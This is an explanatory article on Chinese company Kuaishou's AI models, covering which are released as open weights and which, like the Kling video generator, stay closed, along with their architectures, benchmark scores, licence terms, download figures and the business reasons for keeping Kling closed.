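# Kuaishou's open-source AI releases and its closed Kling video model

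## Which models has Kuaishou released, and which has it kept closed?

Kuaishou Technology is a Chinese internet company best known for its short-video app, called Kwai in many other countries. Su Hua and Cheng Yixiao founded the company in 2011. It is based in Beijing and has been listed in Hong Kong since 2021. In recent years it has also trained its own AI models. The most prominent is Kling, a video generator available through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to Kuaishou's servers). Kuaishou has also released many other models for anyone to download.

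*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models by how much the developer releases. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an API. An open-weight model also comes with its weights, the numbers learned in training, and an open-source model comes with the training data and code as well. Kling is closed. LivePortrait, which animates photographs of faces, is open-weight. Kuaishou published the trained model and the code to run it, but part of the training data came from a private collection.

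Fully open-source releases are harder to find, and the closest is probably GoLongRL. Kuaishou's Klear team lists two GoLongRL models and a dataset of the same name on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. A strict definition of open source would also require the training code.

Many people use "open source" more loosely. *RAVEN-Eval* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for AI video, counts a model as open source if its official weights are downloadable, and even by that definition lists Kling 3.0 as closed. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026) is more careful, noting that a download implies nothing about the data, the training code or the licence. Kuaishou's own announcements use the term loosely, so "open-sourced" in them is best read as "open weights" unless there is evidence that more was released.

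The table lists the main models by date. "B" means billion parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the active number is in brackets.

| Date | Model | Team | Type | Size | Built on | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | KwaiYii | Kuaishou AI team | Language | 13B, later 175B | Own training | Service; no sign of published weights |
| 6 June 2024 | Kling | Kling Team | Video | – | – | Closed |
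| 4 July 2024 | LivePortrait | Kling Team | Portrait animation | 0.13B | Face vid2vid design | Open weights |
| 6 July 2024 | Kolors | Kolors team | Image | – | SDXL-type U-Net, ChatGLM3-6B text encoder | Open weights |
| 26 June 2025 | Keye-VL-8B | Keye Team | Image and video understanding | 8B | Qwen3-8B | Open weights |
| August 2025 | Klear-Reasoner-8B | Klear Team | Reasoning | 8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Open weights |
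| 5 September 2025 | Klear-46B-A2.5B | Klear Team | Language | 46B (2.5B) | Own training | Open weights |
| 15 September 2025 | KAT-Dev | Kwaipilot | Coding | 32B | Qwen3-32B | Open weights |
| By October 2025 | KAT-Coder | Kwaipilot | Coding | – | – | Closed |
| 12 November 2025 | Klear-AgentForge-8B | Klear Team | Language | 8B | – | Open weights |
| March 2026 | KAT-Coder-V2 | KwaiKAT | Coding | – | – | Closed |
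| June 2026 | Keye-VL-2.0-30B-A3B | Keye Team | Image and video understanding | 30B (3B) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Open weights |
| July 2026 | KAT-Coder-V2.5 | KwaiKAT | Coding | – | – | Closed |
| July 2026 or later | KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev | Kwaipilot | Coding | 35B (3B) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open weights |
| October 2026 | Kling 4.0 | Kling Team | Video | – | – | Closed |
| 17 November 2026 | Kling Image 4.0 | Kling | Image | – | – | App and API; no sign of published weights |

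### KwaiYii and the summer of 2024

KwaiYii, a large language model, came first. On 18 August 2023, Kuaishou began publicly testing an Android chat service that ran on the model's 13-billion-parameter version, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou publicly launches its own large language model that takes on GPT3.5* (2023). Pandaily's *Kuaishou’s Self-Developed Large-Scale Model ‘KwaiYii’ Makes Its Debut* adds that the company's business teams had access through APIs. Both outlets drew on KwaiYii's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and neither mentions the model being available to download.

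Kuaishou's later work on KwaiYii also stayed inside the company. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2023), all Kuaishou employees, trained a mathematics version, described in *KwaiYiiMath*. Kuaishou Tech, which publishes the company's engineering articles, later described the model's growth from 13 to 175 billion parameters and its use in a companion chatbot. Kuaishou most likely never published the KwaiYii weights, though it does not seem to have said so outright.

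The split between open and closed models dates from the summer of 2024. In a press release, Kuaishou (2024) said that it launched Kling on 6 June and announced the opening of Kolors at a forum on 6 July. LivePortrait, the other open model, came out on 4 July. Both open releases came within thirty days after Kling's launch, so Kuaishou did not stop sharing models once it had one to sell.

The same managers were responsible for LivePortrait, which Kuaishou released for download, and Kling, which it kept on its own servers. Wan Pengfei, who headed the company's visual generation centre and presented the new version of Kling at the forum, is an author of the LivePortrait paper. So is Zhang Di, then head of the company's AI model team.

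### How LivePortrait animates a face

*LivePortrait* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) animates a still portrait to match the movements of a face in a video, called the driving video. Many rival systems used diffusion, which builds an image from noise in repeated steps and needs a lot of computing power. LivePortrait instead represents a face with a small set of 3D points, which the model learns to place by itself.

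A motion extractor looks at a face and estimates these points in a neutral position, along with the head's rotation, the expression, the scale and the position. The points on the moving face then follow from

x = s · (x_c R + δ) + t

Here x_c is the set of neutral points, R is the rotation, δ is the displacement due to the expression, s is the scale and t is the shift. Every frame uses the x_c of the person in the photograph and takes the other four values from the face in the driving video, so the face moves while its identity stays more or less the same.

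An appearance extractor turns the photograph into a three-dimensional block of visual features. A warping module moves those features from the old points to the new ones, and a generator produces a 512-by-512-pixel image from the result. A small network then shifts the points so that the shoulders line up with the original picture, which lets the user paste the animated head back into a larger photograph. Two more small networks adjust the eyes and lips.

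All of this is small. On the Hugging Face page, Guo and colleagues give the size and speed of each part on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card:

| Module | Parameters (millions) | Time per run (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance extractor | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Motion extractor | 28.12 | 0.84 |
| Warping module | 45.53 | 5.21 |
| Generator | 55.37 | 7.59 |
| Stitching, eye and lip modules | 0.23 | 0.31 |

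The modules total about 130 million parameters. The paper's headline speed, 12.8 milliseconds per frame, equals the time for the warping module and the generator alone. Adding motion extraction and the small adjusting networks brings it to just under 14 milliseconds, or about 72 frames a second, excluding the appearance extractor, which needs to run only once per photograph. That is still well above the frame rate of ordinary video, so the omission hardly matters in practice. These are the developers' own measurements from July 2024. The developers warn that an Apple computer may be 20 times slower.

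The team trained the model on 69 million video frames of about 18,900 people, plus 60,000 stylised portraits such as anime faces. Stylised videos were scarce, so the team treated each stylised portrait as a one-frame video.

### How Kolors draws an image

Kolors is a latent diffusion model. During training, a network called an autoencoder compresses each picture into a code, the "latent", and a second network learns to remove noise added to these codes. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes the noise over a series of steps, guided by the user's text. The autoencoder then turns the finished code into pixels. The example in *Kolors*, Hugging Face's guide to running the model, uses 25 steps.

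Kolors removes noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it again. This design was well established by mid-2024, and SDXL, an earlier open image model from Stability AI, used the same type. The text encoder in Kolors was more unusual. Imagen and Stable Diffusion 3 relied on a language model called T5 to interpret the user's request, while Kolors uses ChatGLM3-6B, a Chinese and English chat model, which helps it follow requests in Chinese and draw Chinese characters. The Kolors team also used another model to rewrite the captions of the training images in more detail, and it finished training on images chosen for their looks.

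The Kolors team reported that human judges in 2024 preferred it to the open models of the day and rated it level with Midjourney v6, a closed model. According to a Kuaishou press release, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an outside research institute, scored Kolors at 75.23 and ranked it second in the world for text-to-image generation. Image models have improved a good deal since then.

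### Klear and its experts

Kuaishou's next large open release was Klear-46B-A2.5B, a general language model that it trained from scratch on more than 22 trillion tokens (word fragments). Kuaishou's *Klear* (2025), the model card on Hugging Face, dates the release to 5 September 2025 and lists a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions.

Klear is a mixture of experts. In each of its 32 layers there are 256 small sub-networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for every token. The eight with the best scores run, together with one shared expert that always runs, and the layer combines their outputs. Of the 46 billion parameters, 2.5 billion take part for any one token:

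2.5 / 46 ≈ 5.4%

The dimensions on Klear's model card imply that each expert has about 5.5 million parameters, so the 256 experts in each of its 32 layers hold roughly 45 of the model's 46 billion parameters. Only nine experts per layer run for each token, and together they have about 1.6 billion parameters. Most of the other 0.9 billion or so used for each token are in parts that every token uses, chiefly the attention layers and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. Running only some of the experts reduces computation, but anyone who wants to run Klear still has to store all 46 billion parameters.

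In Kuaishou's own tests in September 2025, the base version of Klear averaged 69.66 across a set of benchmarks, against 69.60 for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which uses all 14 billion of its parameters for every token. This supports the claim that Klear is efficient, at least compared with models that use all their parameters. But Alibaba's mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged 70.41 with fewer total parameters and only slightly more in use for each token. The gap between the instruction-tuned versions was far larger on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Klear scored 28.3 and the updated Qwen model scored 75.

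Klear-Reasoner-8B, from the same team a month earlier, had a shorter training process. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) started with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base and trained it on 1.5 million worked answers to mathematics and coding problems, all written by a DeepSeek model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from its successes and failures. The paper's main contribution concerns this second stage.

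The usual method multiplies each token's effect on the model by a ratio r, which is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. When an update pushes r outside a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, the method drops the token to keep training stable. Su and colleagues argue that this discards useful information, both from rare but promising steps and from mistakes. Their variant keeps the token and sets the multiplier to the nearest limit of the range.

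In the team's own tests, reported in August 2025, the model scored 90.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.2% on AIME 2025. Its score on LiveCodeBench V6, a coding test, is less certain because the paper's abstract gives 58.1% and the introduction gives 55.4%. A later model of the same size, *Klear-AgentForge-8B* (2025), also has open weights.

### Coding models: KAT-Dev open, KAT-Coder closed

Kwaipilot, Kuaishou's coding-model team, first published models under the name KwaiCoder. One of them, KwaiCoder-23B-A4B-v1, is a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active. With the KAT series, the team began keeping its best models closed.

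Kwaipilot has released KAT-Dev, a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, but has kept KAT-Coder proprietary. Its model card, *KAT-Dev*, calls KAT-Coder "our strongest proprietary coder model" and links to what was then a free trial on Kuaishou's StreamLake platform. A hosting company's listing, *Kwaipilot/KAT-Dev* (2025), dates the open model to 15 September 2025. In October, *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described KAT-Coder but identified KAT-Dev as the open-sourced model.

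Later versions kept to this arrangement. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) calls the model "publicly available", but the link leads to a StreamLake product page, so "public" here means open to customers. Kuaishou measured it at 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, just behind the 80.8% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from July, likewise offers a service. This time an open relative followed, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, and Kuaishou's own scores for the two allow a rough estimate of how much it held back:

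| Benchmark | KAT-Coder-V2.5 (closed) | KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev (open) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 65.2 | 45.96 |
| KAT Code Bench (Kuaishou's own) | 53.1 | 46.21 |
| PinchBench | 94.9 | 93.43 |

The two models score almost the same on PinchBench, which tests the use of software tools. The gap is 19 points on SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs across large code bases. The two models' scores come from separate test runs, so small differences mean little, but a 19-point gap is too large to be noise.

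The open version also uses a different base model. Kwaipilot's *KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev* describes how the team applied most of the V2.5 training recipe to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, training collapsed in the second round because the model had started issuing dozens of tool calls at once, sometimes more than 70. The team fixed the problem by penalizing this behavior.

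It is hard to say how much the recipe added. In Kwaipilot's tests, the Qwen model scored 40.63 on SWE-bench Pro before the extra training, so the gain was about five points. But Kwaipilot's results for the Qwen model differ from Alibaba's official ones by roughly ten points, which Kwaipilot attributes to the test setup.

### Keye-VL

The Keye Team's models take text, images and video as input and produce text. Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL* (2025) announced the first of these models on 26 June 2025. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes it as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B combined with an image encoder initialized from SigLIP, an open model. Version 1.5 and its report, *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), followed in September.

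Kuaishou has released the checkpoints of the current version, Keye-VL-2.0-30B-A3B, which is for long videos. An ordinary language model compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation when an hour of video fills the input. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) adapts a method from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. A quick first pass scores the earlier tokens, and the full calculation then covers only the 2,048 that score highest, which is less than 1% of the maximum input of about 256,000 tokens. In Kuaishou's own tests of June 2026, the model did better than others of similar size, and better than Google's Gemini 3 Flash on several tasks that involve finding the right moment in a video.

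Keye-VL-2.0 is also built on a Qwen model, as are Klear-Reasoner and both open KAT models in the table. For each, Kuaishou further trained weights that Alibaba had already made public, then released the result. Kuaishou contributed more with Klear-46B-A2.5B, since it paid for all of that model's training.

### The image models after Kolors

Kolors is the only model line that appears to have gone from open to closed. *Lens* (2026), a paper on training image generators, cites the Kling app's web address for Kolors 2.0 instead of the usual paper or download page. It seems that Kolors 2.0 was part of the commercial product by then.

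The name also changed. TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026) reports on the newest image model, released on 17 November 2026. The model can produce up to ten matching pictures from one request and fit up to 2,000 characters of text into an image. Kuaishou is aiming it at advertising, storyboards and online shops, and offers it to developers and companies through an API. TechNode mentions no downloadable weights, and Kuaishou does not appear to have explained the change. The Kolors weights of July 2024 seem to be the last it has published for a general image generator.

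## What do the licences allow, and how have outsiders used the models?

Kolors has the most complicated licence of Kuaishou's open models. Its Hugging Face page is tagged Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use with few conditions, but in the description below the tag, Kuaishou applies that licence only to the code. Academic researchers may use Kolors freely, while commercial users should complete a questionnaire and email it to the company "for registration". The questionnaire's Chinese file name translates as "application for commercial authorization", which suggests that permission may not be automatic.

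The weights come with a separate licence in Chinese and English, and the two texts disagree about who needs permission to use Kolors commercially.

### The two texts of the Kolors licence

Clause 2(c) of Kuaishou's *模型许可协议* ("Model License Agreement", 2024) sets the commercial terms. In the November 2024 copy, the Chinese text requires permission for any commercial use, and Kuaishou may refuse it. The English text requires permission only for cloud computing vendors and for companies with more than 100 million monthly users. It counts users in the month before the model's release, which was June 2024, so a company that grew past 100 million later would not need permission for this version.

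The file's revision history shows how the conflict arose. Kuaishou's original licence, "The Kolors-3B License", let companies use the model commercially for free after registering. The registration link led to the website of Zhipu, the Chinese company that developed the ChatGLM3 language model used in Kolors. Much of the wording also matches Zhipu's licence for a video model, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *The CogVideoX License*. Kuaishou probably adapted a Zhipu template and left the link in place.

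In *UPDATE LICENSE*, the project contributor dengjincan then replaced this text with a much longer agreement, whose English and Chinese versions both required permission for commercial use. The English version still defined the documentation as the manuals for "Tencent Hunyuan", and under clause 2(c) only Tencent could grant commercial rights. After the team had changed the name to Kuaishou, DJCan rewrote the English clause in *Update MODEL_LICENSE* to cover only cloud vendors and very large companies. In the Chinese text, that edit changed only the contact address.

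The conflict therefore looks like an editing mistake. The agreement does not tie either text to a country, so Kuaishou probably did not intend stricter terms for users in China.

There is no sign that Kuaishou has corrected it. The edits date from about July 2024, judging by a Hugging Face file list from October 2024. The licence file in Kwai-Kolors' *Kolors-diffusers*, a second official copy of the model, was nine months old in April 2025. SceneWorks' *kolors-mlx*, an outside conversion of Kolors for Apple computers, appeared in July 2026 with a licence file of the same size, 14.9 kB. This suggests the text had not changed, although different files can have the same size.

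### May a design studio sell images made with Kolors?

Suppose a ten-person design studio makes illustrations with Kolors and sells them to clients. It is not a cloud vendor and has far fewer than 100 million users.

Under the English text, the studio may go ahead without asking permission. Kuaishou claims ownership of the model but not of the pictures users make with it. The studio probably does not have to attach the licence to each picture, since that duty applies to people who distribute the model, a modified version of it or a product that uses it. The studio must still obey the law and Kuaishou's service agreement.

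Under the Chinese text, the studio needs Kuaishou's permission before making pictures for sale, because that is a commercial use of the model even if the studio doesn't sell the model itself. Until Kuaishou agrees, the studio has no rights under the licence.

The agreement has no clause on which language prevails. It places disputes under mainland Chinese law and in the court where the licensor is located, which for Kuaishou probably means Beijing. Under Article 498 of China's Civil Code, courts resolve doubts about a standard term against the party that supplied it, which would favour the studio. Kuaishou could answer that, in its English description on Hugging Face, it also asks commercial users to register. The studio would take a real risk by relying on the English text alone, and a foreign studio would have to argue its case in a Chinese court.

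Clause 5(c) of the English text, which has no equivalent in the Chinese text, requires the user to defend Kuaishou against other people's claims over the user's use of the model, and to cover the costs. If an artist sued Kuaishou over the studio's pictures, the studio could therefore have to pay those costs.

### The ban on improving other models

Clause 3(b) forbids users to improve other models with Kolors or its pictures. The texts differ here too. The Chinese one covers "any other model", while the English one covers "any other large model" and does not define "large". A university group that trained a small detector of AI-made images on Kolors pictures would violate the Chinese text but probably not the English one.

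Both texts make an exception for Kolors itself and for its "Model Derivatives", so users may, for example, adapt Kolors to a particular style. Derivatives also include separate models trained to perform like Kolors, and the English text specifically mentions training on synthetic data. Together, these clauses seem to allow imitations of Kolors but keep them under Kuaishou's terms. Anyone who mixed Kolors pictures into the training data of an unrelated image generator would break the licence.

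The restriction makes Kolors less open than its Apache tag suggests. Neither Apache 2.0 nor the MIT licence prohibits training other models. LLM Reference, a directory of AI models, lists Kolors as Apache 2.0 with commercial use permitted. Anyone relying on that entry would miss both the permission requirement and the limit on training.

### The other licences

Kuaishou's other open models mostly have simpler terms:

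| Model | Licence for the weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Kolors | Kuaishou's own | With permission (Chinese text); free for most companies (English text) |
| LivePortrait | MIT | Yes, after replacing the face detector |
| Klear-46B-A2.5B | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Klear-AgentForge-8B | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| KwaiCoder-AutoThink-preview | Kwaipilot's own | Yes, according to its model card |
| KAT-V1-40B | Kwaipilot's own | Depends on the licence text |
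| KAT-Dev-72B-Exp | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

Kuaishou's model card for Klear-46B-A2.5B lists an Apache 2.0 licence. The hosting company Featherless lists the same licence for two lower-profile models on its pages *Kwai-Klear/Klear-AgentForge-8B* (2025) and *Kwaipilot/KAT-Dev-72B-Exp* (2025). KAT-Dev-72B-Exp is an experimental version of the closed KAT-Coder, so Kuaishou has released at least one close relative of a commercial model under a permissive licence.

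According to Kwaipilot's model card, *KwaiCoder AutoThink preview*, the MIT licence covers the repository, a separate "Model License" covers the model, and the models support commercial use. MLX Community's *mlx-community/KwaiCoder-AutoThink-preview-8bit* records the model's licence label on Hugging Face as "other" and the licence's name as "kwaipilot-license". Kwaipilot used the same licence name for KAT-V1-40B, which *KAT-V1* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls "open-source". A custom licence can allow commercial use and still restrict it in other ways, so a company should read the licence before relying on that description.

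Kwaipilot released KAT-Dev-72B-Exp under a permissive licence in October 2025, three months after the KAT-V1 report, but this is too little evidence to show a change of policy. The text of the model card for its newest coding model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, includes instructions for running the model but not the terms of use. Users need to check the licence that comes with the files, as they do for each version of Keye-VL.

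### Terms that come with other people's parts

Even a permissive licence covers only what the licensor owns, and several of Kuaishou's releases include other developers' work. LivePortrait is the clearest case. Bilcke (2024), who built a face-editing demo on it, reproduces Kuaishou's MIT licence with a notice about InsightFace, a separate face-analysis project. InsightFace's code is free for commercial use, but its trained models are for non-commercial research only. Kuaishou therefore tells commercial users to replace InsightFace's detection models.

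LivePortrait's download folder includes two small model files that find the face in a picture and mark points on it before the animation starts. Both belong to a package called buffalo_l, and InsightFace offers companies a paid licence for it in *Face Recognition Model Licensing*.

Users can also replace the detector. An outside add-on brings LivePortrait to ComfyUI, a popular program for connecting image and video tools into a workflow, and it can use MediaPipe instead of InsightFace. According to ComfyOnline's *ComfyUI LivePortraitKJ*, MediaPipe is a bit worse at finding faces and cannot use the graphics card on Windows, but it is much faster than InsightFace on an ordinary processor. These drawbacks seem minor for a company that wants to avoid the licence fee.

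Users can easily overlook the limit on commercial use of LivePortrait or overestimate its scope. Guo and colleagues gave its model card a plain MIT tag, which contains no warning. Replicate's hosted version, *fofr/live-portrait*, carries a warning that nobody may use it commercially. That warning applies to the version that includes InsightFace, but according to the same page, Kuaishou's own code and weights are under the MIT licence.

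The borrowed part of Kolors is much bigger. It is Zhipu's ChatGLM3-6B, which has about 6 billion parameters. Hugging Face describes it as "frozen", meaning that Kuaishou did not change it when training Kolors. If the "3B" in the name of the original Kolors licence refers to the image network, Zhipu's part is about twice the size of the part Kuaishou trained.

The English text of Kuaishou's licence grants only rights "owned by Us", so it cannot replace Zhipu's terms for ChatGLM3. Commercial users have to check those terms as well.

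The language models built on Alibaba's Qwen raise fewer difficulties. Kwai-AutoSQL, a Hugging Face account with no confirmed link to Kuaishou, lists the licence of Qwen3-32B, which is also the base of KAT-Dev, as Apache 2.0. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting point for Klear-Reasoner-8B, under the same licence. Apache 2.0 lets developers modify a model and release the result under a different licence, as long as they keep the original notices and add a notice of the changes to modified files.

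KwaiCoder's origin is less clear. The tag "qwen2" on MLX Community's *KwaiCoder-AutoThink-preview-3bit* identifies the model's architecture. This makes an Alibaba base likely, but a developer can also train that architecture from scratch. KwaiCoder has 40.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2 series has no model of that size, so Kuaishou would have had to enlarge any base model it used.

### How much people use the models

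LivePortrait has attracted the most interest on GitHub, where users "star" projects they like or want to find again. In March 2025 it had 14,437 stars and 1,558 forks (copies that other users can modify), according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. By 14 June 2026 it had about 18,500 stars and 1,900 forks, according to Star History's *KlingAIResearch/LivePortrait* (2026). Nearly four-fifths of those stars came in the project's first nine months.

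Kolors had 4,601 stars by May 2026, according to SourcePulse's *Kolors by Kwai-Kolors*, or about a quarter of LivePortrait's total. Downloads from Hugging Face give a different picture:

| Model | Downloads in a month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Kolors, Diffusers version | 11,340 | December 2024 |
| Kolors, original version | 1,767 | April 2025 |
| KwaiCoder-AutoThink-preview | 48 | August 2025 |
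| KAT-Dev | 60 | June 2026 |
| LivePortrait | 7,587 | July 2026 |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev | 45,593 | September 2026 |

In September, the newest language model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, had six times as many downloads as LivePortrait. The comparison favours the newer model, which had just been released, while LivePortrait was two years old. KAT-Dev had only 60 downloads in a month about nine months after its release, which suggests that interest in a coding model fades once a better one appears. Interest in LivePortrait seems to have lasted much longer, but one count for each of these models is not enough to show how downloads changed over time.

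The gap between the two Kolors rows probably reflects convenience, because Diffusers, Hugging Face's standard software library for image generators, can load the Diffusers version with a few lines of code. The counts are also four months apart, so a general decline could explain some of the difference. On Hugging Face, the Diffusers version's page listed one demo app, while the original version's page listed 56.

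In July 2026, Guo and colleagues' model card for LivePortrait listed 100 demo apps under "Spaces", though the real total could be higher because 100 may be a display limit. The same page showed only one further-trained version and one compressed version. People seem to use LivePortrait as a finished tool inside other software and rarely retrain it. This may be partly because Kuaishou released only the models and the code for running them.

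In July and August 2024, Kuaishou published add-ons for Kolors that control the layout or a person's pose, copy a face from a reference photo or fill in part of a picture, according to a copy of the project's page from Hugging Face. It also published code for training Kolors on a user's own images. On 1 September it released a demo that puts clothes on a person in a photo.

Outsiders have also adapted Kolors to other hardware and software. The model collection for Huawei's Ascend chips includes a version, and SceneWorks' conversion runs on Apple's MLX software. Kijai, an independent developer, wrote ComfyUI add-ons for both Kolors and LivePortrait. Replicate offers Kolors as a hosted model and links to the weights licence. Both texts of the licence require cloud vendors to get permission, but Replicate's page does not show whether anyone got it.

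Official download counts miss much of this activity. LivePortrait users can also get the weights from Google Drive or Baidu's file service, and the hosted version on Replicate uses a copy that Kijai converted. That version had run 88,800 times by May 2026 without requiring its users to download anything from Kuaishou. The counts can also overstate use, because one person or an automated system may download the same files many times. Stars do not show that anyone ran the model.

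The official download count for KwaiCoder-AutoThink-preview may leave out much of the model's use. Its official page recorded 48 downloads in a month and listed 13 compressed versions, most or all of them probably made by outsiders. The original model takes up about 81 GB of storage (40.6 billion parameters at two bytes each), while MLX Community's most compressed version takes up 17.8 GB, small enough to be practical on a well-equipped laptop. Many users may well have chosen a compressed copy, and Kuaishou's page does not include those downloads.

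### Complaints about the Kolors licence

Two users discussed the Kolors licence terms on Hugging Face. One, balikita, complained in *this model is non-commercial (despite being mostly SDXL)* that the licence was more restrictive than the community licence of Stability AI, the company behind SDXL. The complaint is fair if the Chinese text or the registration request applies, because Stability AI's licence lets individuals and small companies use its models commercially without asking permission. Under the English text, Kolors would be more generous for most companies, because Stability AI requires companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy a licence.

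The remark that Kolors is "mostly SDXL" is harder to assess. Their shared network type does not prove that Kuaishou reused SDXL's weights.

The other user, thomaskalnik, had followed the official procedure and emailed the form to Kuaishou. After receiving no response, thomaskalnik asked in *Commercial use*, in Chinese and English, whom to contact instead. Neither thread had a public reply by November 2025. Kuaishou may have answered by email, and two posts are too few to show how it usually treats applicants. But an unanswered form has the same effect as a refusal for a company that follows the Chinese text.

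## Why does Kling stay closed, and what does its team still publish?

Kuaishou does not seem to have explained publicly why it keeps Kling closed, though an executive may have touched on it in an interview or on an earnings call. The company did explain why it opened Kolors. In its press release *快手大模型首次集体亮相 用AI重塑内容与商业生态* (2024), it said it wanted to energise the industry and help build a community around image generation. In the same release, it announced a website, longer clips and camera controls for Kling.

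In the Hugging Face thread *is there any plan to open source release of Kling*, shivshankar asked whether Kuaishou would release the model for academic research. The thread shows no reply. The closest thing to an explanation comes from a developer of ReCamMaster, a research model from Kling's team, who wrote that "company policies" prevented the team from publishing the code. The developer did not give the reasons for those policies, so Kuaishou's motives have to be inferred from its actions.

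### Kling as a business

Kuaishou probably keeps Kling closed because it sells access to the model. In July 2025, Caixin's *Google Is Our Biggest Rival, Kuaishou’s AI Video Chief Says* (2025) quoted Wan Pengfei, the head of Kuaishou's visual generation centre, on Google's strength in technology, computing infrastructure and talent. A longer version of the interview, Caixin's *Exclusive Interview with Kuaishou’s Koling* (2025), includes the argument that the video market is so large that even a small gain in share matters. These remarks fit the commercial explanation, although they do not directly address openness.

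Kling's sales have grown quickly. The table shows its annualised revenue, calculated by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve or, in the last row, one quarter's revenue by four.

| Period | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Over $100 million |
| December 2025 | $240 million |
| March 2026 | Over $500 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $500 million |

The 2025 figures come from Kuaishou's *可灵AI年化收入运行率在2025年12月达2.4亿美元* (2026), a press release that also says Kling has more than 60 million creators and 30,000 business customers. The March 2026 figure comes from a press report repeated in 杨's *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The last row is the RMB 850 million reported in TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026), converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

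If these figures are comparable, most of the growth in the first half of 2026 came before April, and sales then stayed roughly level. But Kuaishou gave its quarterly figure only as "more than" RMB 850 million, and the March report may have counted revenue differently.

Kling still brought in only about 2.4% of Kuaishou's RMB 35.5 billion revenue in the second quarter, but it accounted for all of the company's growth. Kuaishou's total revenue rose 1.4% from a year earlier, or about RMB 490 million, while Kling's more than tripled, an increase of at least RMB 560 million. Revenue from everything else must have fallen slightly.

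Investors have put a high price on that growth. On 2 July 2026, Kuaishou told the Hong Kong stock exchange that Kling was raising about $3 billion from outside investors. Jiang (2026) called it the world's largest round for a developer of AI video models in *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*. 杨 later put the amount at $2.8 billion. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI raises nearly $3 billion in funding* (2026) reported that the investors included Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud unit, and that the expected valuation was $18 billion. That is about 36 times Kling's annualised revenue, so most of the valuation depends on sales Kling has yet to make.

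The money is meant to help Kling operate independently. Kling now has its own offices and team, although Kuaishou still owns most of it. Investors expect it to list in Hong Kong. By late September 2026, Kling's valuation was higher than Kuaishou's market value of about $17 billion.

*Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (TechNode, 2026) reports that a state-backed AI fund agreed at the end of August to pay RMB 1.4 billion for about 1.14% of Kling. The price again implies a valuation of about $18 billion. The fund also received redemption rights, which usually let an investor demand its money back if an agreed event, often a stock-market listing, does not happen by a deadline. Kling's managers so have strong reasons to protect its revenue until it lists.

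Kuaishou launched Kling as a closed service in June 2024, two years before the funding round and before Kling had any sales to protect, so neither can explain the original decision. The company may have planned to charge for the model from the start. The new investors make it harder to open the model now.

### What would Kling lose by releasing its weights?

The most direct threat would come from cloud companies. Anyone with the weights and enough graphics cards could offer Kling to the public and charge less than Kuaishou, because they wouldn't have to recover its training costs. Kuaishou could forbid this in the licence, as it did for cloud vendors that want to use Kolors commercially. That would deter big companies with a reputation to protect, but small hosts abroad would be hard to pursue.

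Rivals could also study the weights or train their own models on Kling's output. This matters because Kling's technical lead is small, if it still has one. According to 杨, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 became the first choice of many creators after its release in July 2026, while Alibaba and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, attract customers with lower prices. Kling's year-on-year growth has slowed from 300% to 200%.

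Not every customer would leave. Most people who make short clips don't own a suitable graphics card, and many would keep paying for a convenient app. Film studios and software companies are better able to run the model themselves. Kuaishou has not said how much of Kling's revenue comes from these businesses, so the loss is hard to estimate.

If Kuaishou opened Kling, it would also benefit. Outsiders would probably build add-ons for the model, as they have for LivePortrait, and researchers would have a reason to base their work on it. Kling's researchers now build their public releases on Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba, which makes a competitor's model more useful. But the benefits of opening Kling would take time and might go mostly to others, while a cheaper copy could reduce Kling's sales within weeks.

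Kuaishou could reduce the risk of losing sales by releasing only an old version of Kling. The first model is more than two years old, and few paying customers would choose it over Kling 4.0, which generates up to 30 seconds of video at once and can extend a clip to two minutes. Kuaishou does not appear to have released even the first model, so fear of losing sales is probably not its only reason for keeping Kling closed. The old weights might reveal design choices that Kling still uses, or the company may see too little benefit in releasing them.

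### Is safety a reason?

A company that hosts its model can refuse a request, check the finished video before the user sees it and suspend an account. It can also withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, or change the rules for everyone at once. Kling AI, for example, reserves the right to revise its agreement with paying developers, *“可灵 AI”API 付费服务协议*, and treats continued use as acceptance.

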